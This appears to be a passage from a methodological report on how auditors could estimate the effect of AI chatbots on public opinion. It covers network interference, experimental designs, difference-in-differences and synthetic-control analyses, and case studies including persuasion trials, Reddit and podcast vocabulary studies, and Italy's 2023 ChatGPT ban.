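opinion = 25 + 2 (if a user) + 0.5 × (average opinion of the person's peers)

With no assistant, everyone settles at 50, because 25 + 0.5 × 50 = 50. If one person in a large country gets the assistant, that person moves to 52 and the average barely changes, so the local effect is 2 points.

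Now suppose everyone gains access to the assistant. Each person rises by 2 points directly. The 2-point rise among their peers adds another 1 point, which in turn adds 0.5, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … is 4, so the country settles at 54 and the population effect is 4 points. Bhadra and Schweinberger give the general form of this equation, in which each person can have a different direct effect and a different weight for every peer. They present it as a teaching example, without endorsing it as a description of real groups.

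An auditor who cannot run the experiment on two copies of the country might instead give the assistant to a random half of the people in one large, well-mixed network. Suppose average opinion then settles at 52, with users at 53 and non-users at 51, a difference of 2 points. The non-users are meant to show what opinion would be without the assistant, but their friends have already moved them by 1 point.

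The auditor could instead assign whole communities, giving the assistant to everyone in some and to nobody in the others. If people listen only to their own community, the treated communities reach 54, the others stay at 50, and the difference is the correct 4 points. If 30% of each community's influence comes from communities in the other arm of the trial, the gap d between the arms has to satisfy

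d = 2 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) × d

which gives d = 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5.

| Who has the assistant | Average among users | Average among non-users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 50 | – |
| Everyone | 54 | – | – |
| A random half of one mixed network | 53 | 51 | 2 |
| Half of the communities, no outside influence | 54 | 50 | 4 |
| Half of the communities, 30% outside influence | 53.25 | 50.75 | 2.5 |

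To correct the last row, the auditor needs a separate measurement of how strongly people influence one another, besides knowing about the 30%. The same 2.5-point gap would appear if the direct effect were 2.5 points and peers had no influence, or if the direct effect were 1.6 points and peers had a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5. The population effect would be 2.5 points in the first case and 16 in the second.

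### What the large persuasion trials measured

Several large trials have shown that a conversation with a chatbot can change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; also published in *Science*) reports the biggest. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

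*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes election experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Lin's team ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland, and another on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. The ballot-measure effects reached double digits on a 100-point scale, several times the effect on the presidential race, where most people already had firm views.

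Two further papers compared chatbots with campaign adverts. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on two issues, in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants and the minimum wage. On tuition, the chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a human advert.

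| Trial | Participants | Immediate effect | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | 9.4 points out of 100 in the average condition | 36–42% after a month, for GPT-4o |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | Over 2,300 | 2–3 points out of 100 | About a third after a month |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025, first study | 5,198 | 0.36 points on a five-point scale | 57% after five weeks |
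| Chen and colleagues, 2026, second study | 6,157 | 12 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model | Not measured |

Most of these effects shrink within weeks, but some may not. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short discussions with a chatbot made people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, depending on which way it argued, and that the effect had grown two weeks later. An auditor therefore can't apply the same rate of decay to every topic.

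Like the earlier experiments with search engines and Wikipedia, all these trials estimate local effects, because everyone around the participants carried on as before. The researchers also secured the participants' attention, which Chen and colleagues (2025) call "forced exposure". Participants in the British experiments had signed up for a paid survey, but the term is slightly strong for them because they could collect their fee after two turns and stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. In the election trials, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

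The models were also instructed to persuade, which an ordinary assistant is not. The trials are therefore better evidence of what a company or campaign could do with a chatbot than of what a deployed assistant does when someone asks it to explain a tax.

### How many people would have the conversation

Outside a survey, a voter has to receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Chen and colleagues analysed both steps in 2025, because most research on AI persuasion had covered only the second. Using real-world costs for getting people's attention, they estimated that a campaign would spend $48 to $74 per voter persuaded by a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. But they judged that traditional campaigning was much easier to scale, since a campaign can buy more television adverts but has few ways to get millions of people to start a political conversation with its chatbot.

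Hackenburg and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own results. The most persuasive conversations in their experiment were long and full of factual claims, and they question whether many people would choose to keep up such conversations. Vargiu and Nai add that in real politics people also hear many opposing messages and can ignore a source they dislike.

This problem is smaller for a popular assistant, because people already open it for other reasons. But a national estimate scaled up from a trial depends heavily on whether the auditor counts all chatbot users (49% of US adults in Pew's surveys) or only the 8% who used chatbots for election information. Multiplying the 9.4-point British average by 49% gives a national shift of 4.6 points. If only the 8% have a conversation like those in the trial, and 40% of the effect remains after a month, the national shift at that point is 0.3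 points.

Multiplying a trial's effect by the share of people who use the assistant can also underestimate the change in average opinion. In the worked example, a trial on isolated individuals finds a local effect of 2 points. If half the country uses the assistant, multiplying gives a predicted rise of 1 point in average opinion, but the rise is 2 points because users influence everyone else. Real users also return to the same assistant for months, whereas no trial in the table gave people more than a few conversations.

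Opinion changes in opposite directions cause a further error. In the second study of the 2026 comparison, Chen and colleagues had each model argue against the participant's existing belief. Compared with a placebo, GPT-5 won over about 21% of people who opposed a policy and 12% of people who supported it. In a country split evenly between supporters and opponents, support would rise by only about 4.5 points because most of the changes would cancel out.

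### Assigning whole communities

If friends influence one another, the natural remedy is to give them all the same treatment. Felton illustrates the key assumption, partial interference, with three pupils. Alice and Bill attend the same school, so Alice's access may affect Bill. Carol attends another school, and the assumption requires that her access affect neither of them. If it holds, comparing treated and untreated schools gives the population effect, at least for influences within a school.

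A weaker assumption allows influence to cross between groups as long as it fades with social distance. Estimates then approach the true effect as the trial grows, but may be biased in any trial of realistic size. Neither assumption holds if a national newspaper changes its coverage because of the assistant, since people in both treated and untreated communities read it.

People must also comply with their assigned condition. Felton cites a recent trial by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani in which groups of people were asked to deactivate social media together. The trial found suggestive evidence that quitting has a larger effect per person when others quit too, but only about a third of the other group members deactivated their accounts. With compliance that low, researchers can estimate only a range for the effect among people who would comply. A trial of an assistant would have the same problem,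 because people in a community without it could borrow a friend's account or use a rival product.

Most people have friends outside their own school or town. Graph cluster randomisation, which Ugander and colleagues introduced in 2013, divides a map of who is connected to whom into tightly knit clusters and assigns everyone in a cluster to the same arm. This reduces influence between arms but makes the estimate less precise. A million people in 20 clusters are closer to 20 observations than to a million, and a single local scandal can distort the comparison.

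A two-stage trial can measure influence between people directly. Researchers first assign each community a share of people who will receive the assistant, such as none, half or all, and then choose the individuals at random. In the worked example with sealed communities, non-users average 50 where nobody has the assistant and 51 where half the community does. That one-point gap can come only from their neighbours, because none of them has the assistant.

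### Summarising what each person was exposed to

Another approach keeps individual assignment but replaces the full list of who has access with a short summary for each person, called an exposure mapping. *Treatment effect estimation under convergent network interference* (Park and Wager, 2026) uses a common one, which consists of a person's own access and the share of their friends who have access. The researcher must know the network and assume that nothing else about the assignment matters, including which friends have the assistant and whether friends of friends have it.

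Park and Wager estimate the effect of a person's own access while other people's access stays as the lottery assigned it. To estimate the population effect, an auditor would have to compare users whose friends all have the assistant with non-users whose friends all lack it. Such people are rare. If half the population has access at random, the chance that a person's ten friends all have it is 1 in 1,024. In practice the auditor would fit a line to the available cases and extrapolate.

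In the worked example's trial that treats a random half of one mixed network, extrapolation would underestimate the population effect if people have many friends whose own friends are mostly different people. A fitted line would put a user with only treated friends at about 53.5 and a non-user with only untreated friends at about 50.5, giving an estimated effect of 3 points instead of 4. The missing point comes from friends of friends and people further away, only half of whom had the assistant in either case.

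Wang and Li work with an estimator that Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues proposed in 2023. It still assumes a known network in which only direct neighbours' access matters, but it lets each neighbour have a different influence. Let Zⱼ be 1 if friend j received the assistant, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version,

estimated effect of j's access on i = Yᵢ × (Zⱼ − p) ÷ (p(1 − p))

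When p is one half, the estimator multiplies person i's opinion by +2 if friend j has the assistant and by −2 if not. A single estimate is nearly useless, but the average over many possible lotteries equals person i's opinion when j has access minus their opinion when j doesn't, because access is assigned at random. Adding these estimates over each person's neighbours and the person's own access, then averaging over everyone, gives an unbiased estimate of the population effect.

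The full method also allows small groups of friends to have a joint effect, as when Ben changes his mind only after hearing an argument from two friends. The researcher has to set the maximum group size in advance. The bound on the estimate's variance grows exponentially with that size, so allowing larger groups soon makes the estimate too noisy to use. Wang and Li show how adjusting for facts such as age or past opinions can reduce the noise, and in large samples the adjustment does not make the estimate less precise.

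### When nobody has a map of the network

An auditor of a chatbot would rarely know who talks politics with whom. *Optimal Experimental Design for Network Experiments Under Interference* (Lebbe and Dey, 2026) reviews the available designs and mentions a method by Yu and colleagues (2022) that does not require this information. The method assumes that the influences of different neighbours add together, and it relies on measuring everyone's opinion before the trial.

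In the worked example, giving the assistant to a random half of participants raised average opinion among all participants from 50 to 52. If influences add up, treating half the people produces half the total effect, so the population effect is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 points. Comparing users with non-users in the same data gave 2 points because it subtracted the influence that had reached the non-users.

The method's weakness is that it attributes any change since the first measurement to the assistant. If a heatwave raised everyone's support by 1 point during the trial, the estimate would become 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6. If only 1% of people received the assistant, the same heatwave would add 100 points to the estimate, more than the scale allows. The method works only if the auditor knows what average opinion would have been without the assistant on the day of the second survey. In a trial lasting a few days, the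 earlier survey may be close enough. Over a year, using the earlier survey amounts to using the launch baseline.

A staggered rollout with random assignment relaxes the assumption that influences add up. The company gives the assistant to a random 10% of people, then to 20%, then to 50%, and researchers measure average opinion at each stage. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu showed in 2022 that researchers can extend a curve through these averages to 100% without knowing the network. Their key assumption is that only small groups of neighbours have joint effects, which keeps the curve simple. Opinions must also settle before each measurement, and nothing else may change them between stages.

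In the worked example, average opinion is 50 before the rollout, 50.4 at 10% and 50.8 at 20%. A straight line through these values reaches 54 at full deployment, which is correct. If unrelated news also raised support by 0.2 points between stages, the line would reach 56, and the estimated effect would be 6 points instead of 4. A threshold would cause an underestimate. If people were embarrassed to support the tax until most of their friends did, opinion might barely change in the early stages.

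Lebbe and Dey note that researchers have mostly evaluated network designs on small or simplified networks. Those evaluations don't establish how well the designs would work on a national population, or whether anyone could run them for a single assistant.

### When anyone may influence anyone

Each design assumes some limit on influence, for example that it stays within communities, passes only between direct neighbours or has additive effects. Guillaume Basse and Edoardo Airoldi proved in *Limitations of Design-Based Causal Inference and A/B Testing Under Arbitrary and Network Interference* (2018) that randomisation alone cannot support an estimate of the effect if a researcher assumes no limit on influence.

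When users influence each other, a person's opinion can depend on who else has the assistant. Among only 30 people, there are 2³⁰ possible lists of who has it, or more than a billion, and each person could hold a different opinion under every one. An experiment reveals opinions under a single list, but the population effect compares opinions under two, the one with everybody and the one with nobody. Without an assumption that links the lists, researchers can't use opinions when half the people have access to infer what opinions would be if everyone did. They could toss one coin to give the assistant to everyone or to no one, but the whole country would then be a single unit, and the trial would have a sample size of one.

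Basse and Airoldi also showed that, under certain models of interference, an unbiased estimator exists but its variance does not shrink as the number of participants grows. A company with a hundred million users therefore cannot assume that its experiments are precise just because they are large.

### Why data on existing friendships cannot replace an experiment

Observing people and their friends without assigning anything would cost less, but the central difficulty is what Charles Manski's *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993) called the reflection problem. A person's opinion tends to match their group's average, but that average is made up of the members' own opinions, much as a mirror image moves with the person in front of it. The match could arise because members influence one another's opinions, because they respond to one another's characteristics, or because they resemble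 each other and live in the same conditions.

To see what the data can reveal, suppose a survey records each person's opinion and use of the assistant in many communities. Let the true relationship be

yᵢ = a + b·tᵢ + w·ȳ + e·t̄

where tᵢ is 1 for a user, ȳ is the community's average opinion and t̄ is the share of users in it. Here b is the direct effect, w is the influence of other people's opinions and e is the influence of their use of the assistant, for example through answers they forward. Averaging the equation over the community, solving for ȳ and substituting the result gives

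yᵢ = a/(1 − w) + b·tᵢ + [(w·b + e)/(1 − w)]·t̄

The survey can at best reveal b and the value of the whole expression in square brackets. If b is 2, that expression equals 2 both when w is 0.5 and e is 0 and when w is 0 and e is 2, so no amount of data of this kind can distinguish the two explanations.

This ambiguity alone would not prevent an auditor from estimating the population effect, which is b plus the bracketed term, or 4 points in both cases. The greater danger is that a also varies between communities. University towns might have many chatbot users and many supporters of a carbon tax for reasons unrelated to the assistant. A survey could then find average support of 54 where everyone uses the assistant and 50 where nobody does, even if it had no effect.

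With data from a single moment, as Bhadra and Schweinberger explain, nobody can tell whether Ana influenced Ben, Ben influenced Ana, or some hidden cause affected both. Following people over time seems to solve this problem, since influence has to come before its result. Suppose monthly surveys show that Ana came to support the tax in March and Ben in May.

Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2011) that even this sequence does not establish influence. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to become friends. If Ana and Ben became friends because both worry about the climate, the same worry could lead each of them to support the tax, and Ana may have done so earlier. Her opinion in March would then predict Ben's in May without having caused it. Controlling for Ben's earlier opinions does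 not generally remove this correlation, because the worry can keep affecting him after the earlier survey.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by measuring every trait that affects both friendship and opinion, but a survey is unlikely to include them all. Assigning the assistant at random makes these measurements unnecessary, because who receives it does not depend on how much Ana or Ben worries about the climate.

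## Baselines estimated from history: launches, bans and gradual rollouts

Only someone who controls access to an assistant can assign it at random, and companies often release a product to everyone at once. An auditor who arrives after the launch must use records such as polls, election results, posts and transcripts to estimate how opinion would have developed without the launch.

National records include opinions that users have passed on to non-users, which a trial of isolated individuals would miss. Comparing whole countries can therefore measure the assistant's effect on the population, provided the auditor can separate that effect from those of other events in the same period.

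### Three ways to project the past forward

Suppose the country with the carbon tax, Home, has two neighbours, North and South, where the assistant never launched. The table gives invented percentages of support for the tax in each country.

| | Home | North | South | Half North, half South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before launch | 47 | 40 | 54 | 47 |
| One year before launch | 48.5 | 41 | 56 | 48.5 |
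| Launch | 50 | 42 | 58 | 50 |
| One year after launch | 54 | 43 | 61 | 52 |

Trend extrapolation uses only Home's own past. Support grew by 1.5 points a year before the launch, so the auditor expects 51.5% a year later and attributes the remaining 2.5 points of the rise to the assistant. This assumes that opinion would have kept changing at its earlier rate. If a summer of heatwaves sped up the change, the auditor would wrongly attribute the weather's effect to the assistant.

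Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that got the product:

effect = (Home after − Home before) − (North after − North before)

This gives (54 − 50) − (43 − 42) = 3 points. North can start from a different level of support, because only the changes matter. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that Home and North would have changed by the same amount if the assistant had not launched. Using South instead gives an effect of only 1 point. The earlier polls cast doubt on both comparisons, since support was already rising more slowly in North than in Home and faster in South. Even a country that had matched Home's trend would be a bad comparison if the heatwave struck only Home.

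Synthetic control builds a better comparison by mixing several unaffected series, called donors. The auditor chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 so that the mix reproduces Home's history before the launch. Here an equal mix of North and South fits exactly. It reaches 52% a year after the launch, so the estimated effect is 2 points. The method assumes that a mix that tracked Home before the launch would have kept tracking it without the launch, and that the launch did not affect the donors. The first assumption is weak if the history is short, because some mix of many donors will fit a few polls by luck. The second fails if people in North read Home's newspapers or reach the assistant through a foreign connection. Support would then rise in North too, and the auditor would underestimate the effect.

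Researchers usually test a synthetic control with placebos. They pretend that each donor country in turn received the product, build a synthetic version of that country from the other donors, and see how often a gap as large as the real one appears. With 20 donors, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which requires Home's gap to be the largest of the 21.

The estimates for Home range from 1 to 3 points, so under a two-point limit the assistant would pass if the auditor compared Home with South and fail if the auditor compared it with North. The choice of comparison also determines which baseline the auditor is estimating. If people in North use a rival assistant, North is closer to the replacement baseline than to the no-technology baseline.

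### Words that appear more often than the trend predicts

Trend extrapolation is most convincing when a steady series suddenly jumps. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues used it in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025) to estimate how many scientists use language models to write. They borrowed the idea from excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier years predict, and applied it to the words in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts.

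For each word they extended the trend from 2021 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected many papers, to 2024:

expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (rise from 2021 to 2022)

Suppose a word appeared in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.1% in 2022. Extending that trend gives an expected share of 1.3% in 2024. If the word appears in 5.3% instead, the excess is 4 percentage points, so something new put it into at least 4% of abstracts. The share that a model helped to write could be much higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding that word. By combining many words, Kobak and colleagues concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

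The COVID-19 pandemic also produced a jump in vocabulary, so a jump alone does not identify its cause. But the excess words of the pandemic were mostly nouns that named a subject, while those of 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives such as "delves" and "showcasing". New research topics rarely make scientists in every field change their style at once. The method still cannot show that anyone's own vocabulary has changed, because an author may have pasted in the model's text.

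### Political comments on Reddit before and after ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to apply difference-in-differences to political expression. It uses 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 users of r/politics, the biggest political forum on Reddit, and compares the three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with the three months after. Because ChatGPT could reach every similar forum, the comparison group is r/politics itself a year earlier. The design assumes that, without ChatGPT, comments would have changed between autumn and winter just as they had the year before.

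Wang and colleagues scored comments from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by counting phrases that one party used more than the other in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" counts as Democratic, for example, and "gas prices" as Republican. They classified commenters as liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning by their average score between June and the start of December 2021.

Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's release moved liberal-leaning commenters' comments 0.0030 further to the left and conservative-leaning commenters' comments 0.0026 further to the right. They equate this with moving a median comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Each shift is also less than a tenth of the standard deviation of all comments, most of which score exactly zero. Comments also became less hostile and less toxic, although the fall in toxicity was significant only at the 10% level.

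Wang and colleagues then ran three falsification tests, each using a false release date for ChatGPT. If Reddit had been polarising anyway, the false dates should also have produced polarisation. With the date moved back a year, liberal-leaning authors appeared to move 0.0033 to the right and conservative-leaning authors 0.0030 to the left. Moving it back six months gave the same pattern. Using the midterm election of 8 November 2022 gave small leftward shifts in both groups, of 0.0009 and 0.0004. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither an existing trend nor the election explains their result.

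But a false date should give an estimate near zero, and two of these tests gave effects as large as the one for the real date, but in the opposite direction. Using the published coefficients to split the result into the change in each year suggests a reason.

| Change in score from autumn to winter | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22, the comparison year | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
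| 2022–23, the year of ChatGPT's release | −0.0001 | −0.0003 |
| Estimated effect of ChatGPT | −0.0030 | +0.0026 |

In Wang and colleagues' data, hardly anything changed when ChatGPT came out. Almost the whole estimate comes from the previous winter, when both groups moved towards the centre. The researchers acknowledge that they measured a departure from the previous year's pattern rather than an absolute divergence, but that pattern may be an artefact of how they classified authors.

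Someone who rarely comments might mention gas prices once in October 2021, and that comment would make them conservative-leaning in the data. If their next few comments contain no listed phrase, they seem to have become more moderate, even though their views haven't changed. This regression to the mean would affect the comparison year, whose autumn falls inside the period used to classify authors, but not the year of ChatGPT's release, which falls entirely outside that period.

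Regression to the mean would also explain the falsification tests. Moving the date back by a year puts the misleading autumn in the "ChatGPT" year. Moving it back by six months puts part of the classification period after the false date in the comparison year. Each of these reverses the sign of the effect.

It would also be strongest among people who comment rarely, since their averages are based on few comments. The estimated shift among less active liberal-leaning authors was 0.0082, compared with 0.0022 among active ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to greater use of ChatGPT by less active authors, whose comments became longer and more machine-like relative to the year before. But in the winter of ChatGPT's release, those authors' comments barely changed in length, and a program for detecting AI text rated them slightly more human than in the autumn. This doesn't prove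 that ChatGPT had no effect. Classifying authors only by comments from before September 2021 would be a simple way to check the result.

The fall in hostility does not have this problem, because Wang and colleagues did not sort authors by hostility. Hostility barely changed in the comparison year and fell by about 0.004 in the year of ChatGPT's release. But that year had a midterm election in November and the comparison year did not, so hostility may have fallen because the campaign had ended. The published falsification tests cover political slant, not hostility, so they do not rule this out. Ordinary news can also affect such data. The slant scores moved briefly to the right in the third week after the release, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a congressional committee's referral of Donald Trump for prosecution.

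To explain the polarisation, Wang and colleagues compared comments written with and without a language model. They found that "LLM-assisted" replies moved towards the position of the post they answered, which would strengthen agreement among people on the same side. But nobody knows which comments a model helped to write, so they used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 and labelled the lowest-scoring 30% of comments as LLM-assisted. A cut-off of this kind labels about 30% of comments as LLM-assisted no matter how many people use ChatGPT.

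The detector also performed badly. It gave the average comment a 28.6% probability of being human, although about three quarters of the period studied came before ChatGPT existed. It gave 13% to a comment whose author openly pasted in ChatGPT's answer, but less than 1% to more than a quarter of all comments. Many of the replies labelled LLM-assisted were therefore probably long human ones, and a long reply is more likely to repeat phrases from the post it answers.

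Wang and colleagues say they measured what authors expressed, not what those authors believed. An auditor checking a limit on beliefs would also need a survey of the same authors.

### ChatGPT's favourite words in human speech

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined whether people have started to say the words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, a change that is easier to trace to its source. People can't paste a model's text into unscripted speech, so they have to produce the words themselves.

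The researchers first had OpenAI's models polish, improve or rephrase human writing, and compared word use before and after. The verb "delve" increased the most. In one set of scientific abstracts, the odds of finding it were about 380 times higher after editing by GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The latest version of the paper searches for such words in 824,634 podcast episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk. A classifier trained on human ratings removed episodes that sounded scripted.

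The synthetic control for "delve" is a weighted mix of other words. Yakura and colleagues picked 100 donor words whose use had followed a similar course over the six years before ChatGPT. They left out the 20 words closest in meaning, because someone who starts saying "delve" may say "explore" less often, and a drop in a donor word's use would exaggerate the rise of "delve". They also excluded words that the models overused or avoided.

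In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its synthetic control in months 13 to 18 after the release (95% interval 22% to 63%). When Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure on each of the 100 donor words, none showed a comparable break, which gives a p-value of 0.010. The rises were 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts, but sports podcasts showed a slight fall.

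A single word could rise for many reasons, so the result for the whole group matters more. Of the 36 words that the models favoured most strongly, 28 were used increasingly often relative to their synthetic controls, 13 of them credibly, meaning that the statistical interval excluded zero. Eight declined, two of them credibly. The average change in growth was about 7% a year, more than twice the upper limit of what random groupings of words produced. Yakura and colleagues also repeated the analysis using 28 earlier dates as false release dates for ChatGPT. The average change was then close to zero, so the favoured words had not already been accelerating.

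A further check found that use of the words ChatGPT avoids stayed within the range expected by chance, though it should have fallen if people were adopting ChatGPT's whole vocabulary. This is possibly because people pick up words by encountering them, and they still encounter the words ChatGPT avoids from everybody else. The finding rules out the idea that human speech is drifting towards ChatGPT's in every respect.

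In an experiment with 496 people, Yakura and colleagues tested whether conversation alone could have such an effect. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot. They used a word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 23% if it had used the alternative. Only 3% noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words. This is a local effect measured within minutes, but it makes the pattern in the podcasts easier to believe.

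The podcasts also show that an estimate can depend heavily on when the audit is done. The use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below its synthetic control, by 15% in science and technology podcasts. An audit in early 2024 would therefore have found a large increase, and one in 2026 a decrease. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI. OpenAI's models also changed, and GPT-5 uses "delve" slightly less than human writers do.

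The weakest assumption is that ChatGPT did not affect the donor words. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that it might affect all language a little, in which case they have measured only how much more it affected the words it uses unusually often. The problem would be worse for opinions. An auditor might use views on issues the assistant rarely discusses as donors for views on the carbon tax, but someone persuaded to support the tax may also change their mind about fuel duty or nuclear power.

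### Why most opinions cannot be traced in this way

The study of word use can link the change to one company's product because of an unusual coincidence. For about 18 months, millions of people used the same model, and that model had verbal habits that few humans shared. A news event might make people say "vaccine" more often, but it is hard to think of one that would explain a simultaneous rise in "delve", "boast" and "meticulous".

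Support for a carbon tax has no such signature. A person who supports it after a conversation with ChatGPT gives a pollster the same "yes" as a person who supports it after reading a newspaper, so the answer doesn't show where the support came from.

An auditor could look for something more distinctive than a "yes", such as an unusual statistic that the assistant often cited about the tax, or an uncommon mistake it kept making about who pays the tax. Counting the people who repeated the statistic or the mistake would show how widely the assistant's material had spread. The count would not show how many people had changed sides because of that material, since a committed supporter may repeat a new argument for a view they already held.

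Signatures also become less reliable as the market changes. Yakura and colleagues stop their main analysis in May 2024, when OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 on its free service, and warn that attribution is harder now that people use models from many companies. If several models share a favourite word or argument, researchers cannot tell from its spread which model people got it from.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

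Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT is the closest case to a national withdrawal of a popular assistant. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy from 31 March to 28 April 2023, after the data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024, *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*). Few people had expected the ban, and neighbouring countries kept access, so researchers could compare Italians with other Europeans before and after it.

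Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, compared with programmers in Austria and France. It then recovered.

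A year later the same researchers replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers over 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison and uses broader measures of output. This time the ban appeared to help less experienced Italian programmers, who became about 10% more likely to record some output on a given day, while experienced ones showed no systematic change in overall output. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's faulty code. They found no sign that the countries had been on different trends before the ban. Still, changing the sample and the measure of output led to nearly opposite main findings about the same ban. This problem may be worse for opinion, which is harder to record than output.

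Italians also quickly found ways around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky built a synthetic Italy from other EU countries and estimated that Google's scaled index of the share of searches about VPNs rose by 52 percentage points on the first working day. The increase faded over the next three days, as it would if people had found what they needed. Use of hard-to-block entrances to Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, rose by about 9% over the week.

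Bolici and colleagues found the same behaviour in Italians' searches and posts. VPN products dominated the searches that rose fastest alongside ChatGPT, which also included PizzaGPT, an Italian substitute website. An auditor who treated April 2023 as Italy without ChatGPT would therefore be studying a mixture of people who had lost it, still used it or had replaced it.

None of these studies measured whether losing ChatGPT changed political opinions. Bolici and colleagues analysed 15,005 posts on X to find out what people thought of Italy's ban, which most disliked. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian companies more exposed to the technology underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the ban. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used the ban to study how language models affect open-source developers' coding, knowledge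 sharing and skills.

Ordinary polls would probably have missed any effect of Italy's month-long ChatGPT ban on public opinion. Suppose that 10% of Italian adults used ChatGPT, that half of them got around the ban, and that support for some policy fell by 5 percentage points among the other half. National support would then fall by 0.25 points. The difference between two polls of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, and reducing that to 0.25 points would take roughly 300,000 respondents per poll. A temporary ban also measures the effect of removing a product rather than the effect of never launching it.

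A planned study can do better. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe a field experiment, published by Chen and Yang in 2019, that gave randomly chosen internet users in China tools to get past censorship. Access alone did not increase their demand for uncensored news, but participants' knowledge and political beliefs changed when the researchers also encouraged them to use that access. An auditor of an assistant would have to record both access and use, because a ban or launch may change the first without changing the second.

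### Products that arrived in one place at a time

The strongest historical evidence comes from products that reached similar places at different times. *The Fox News Effect* (2007), by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, examines the early spread of Fox News, a conservative American news channel. The channel began broadcasting in October 1996, but viewers could watch it only if their local cable company carried it. By November 2000, cable companies carried it in about a fifth of the towns in the study.

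DellaVigna and Kaplan compared the change in the Republican share of the presidential vote between 1996 and 2000 across 9,256 towns, some of which had Fox News on cable. Which towns had the channel looked largely haphazard after they adjusted for features of the towns and their cable systems. The Republican share rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had it. National events such as the impeachment of Bill Clinton affected both groups of towns, so subtracting one change from the other removed any effect common to both.

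The comparison was also fairly specific to one broadcaster, because people in both groups could watch the other national networks. The result includes residents who never watched Fox News but talked to neighbours who did, so it is less informative about individual viewers. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that the channel persuaded 3% to 28% of its audience to vote Republican, depending on how they counted the audience.

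Facebook spread in a similar way, opening at Harvard in February 2004 and then admitting students at other colleges in stages. Early users needed an email address from a participating college, so most students elsewhere could not join. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin matched the dates of Facebook's arrival at 775 colleges with surveys of students' health. After it arrived, students' scores on an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations relative to those of students at colleges that did not yet have it. The same design would work for political opinions if the surveys had included questions about them.

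If an assistant reaches different places at different times and its effect grows, using earlier recipients as the comparison for later ones can hide the effect. Suppose an assistant raises support by one point in each year after it arrives, and Town A gets it a year before Town B. In B's first year with the assistant, support rises by one point in both towns, so an auditor who used A as the comparison for B would find no effect. Some standard statistical programs make this comparison automatically, so the auditor has to restrict the comparison group to places that do not yet have the product.

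ChatGPT instead opened to most of the world on the same day, and Yakura and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 100 million users within two months. The countries left out included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Their governments control much of the news, so they would make poor donors for a study of American or Italian opinion.

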